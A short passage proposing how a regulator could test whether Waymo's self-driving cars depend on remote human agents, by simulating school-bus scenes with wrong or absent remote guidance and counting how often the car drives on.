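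Where a safe way to stop exists, a company could test whether it relies on its supervisors by taking away their help. Waymo, for example, could simulate school bus scenes in which the remote agent always gives the wrong answer or none at all, and count how often the car drives on. If the car never did so in 3,000 varied scenes, the true rate for scenes of that kind would be below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A regulator could reasonably leave the agents' training to Waymo and ask it to repeat the test after each major update. If the car drove on in one scene out of ten, the agents would be part of the safety system, and the regulator would have good reason to examine them individually.
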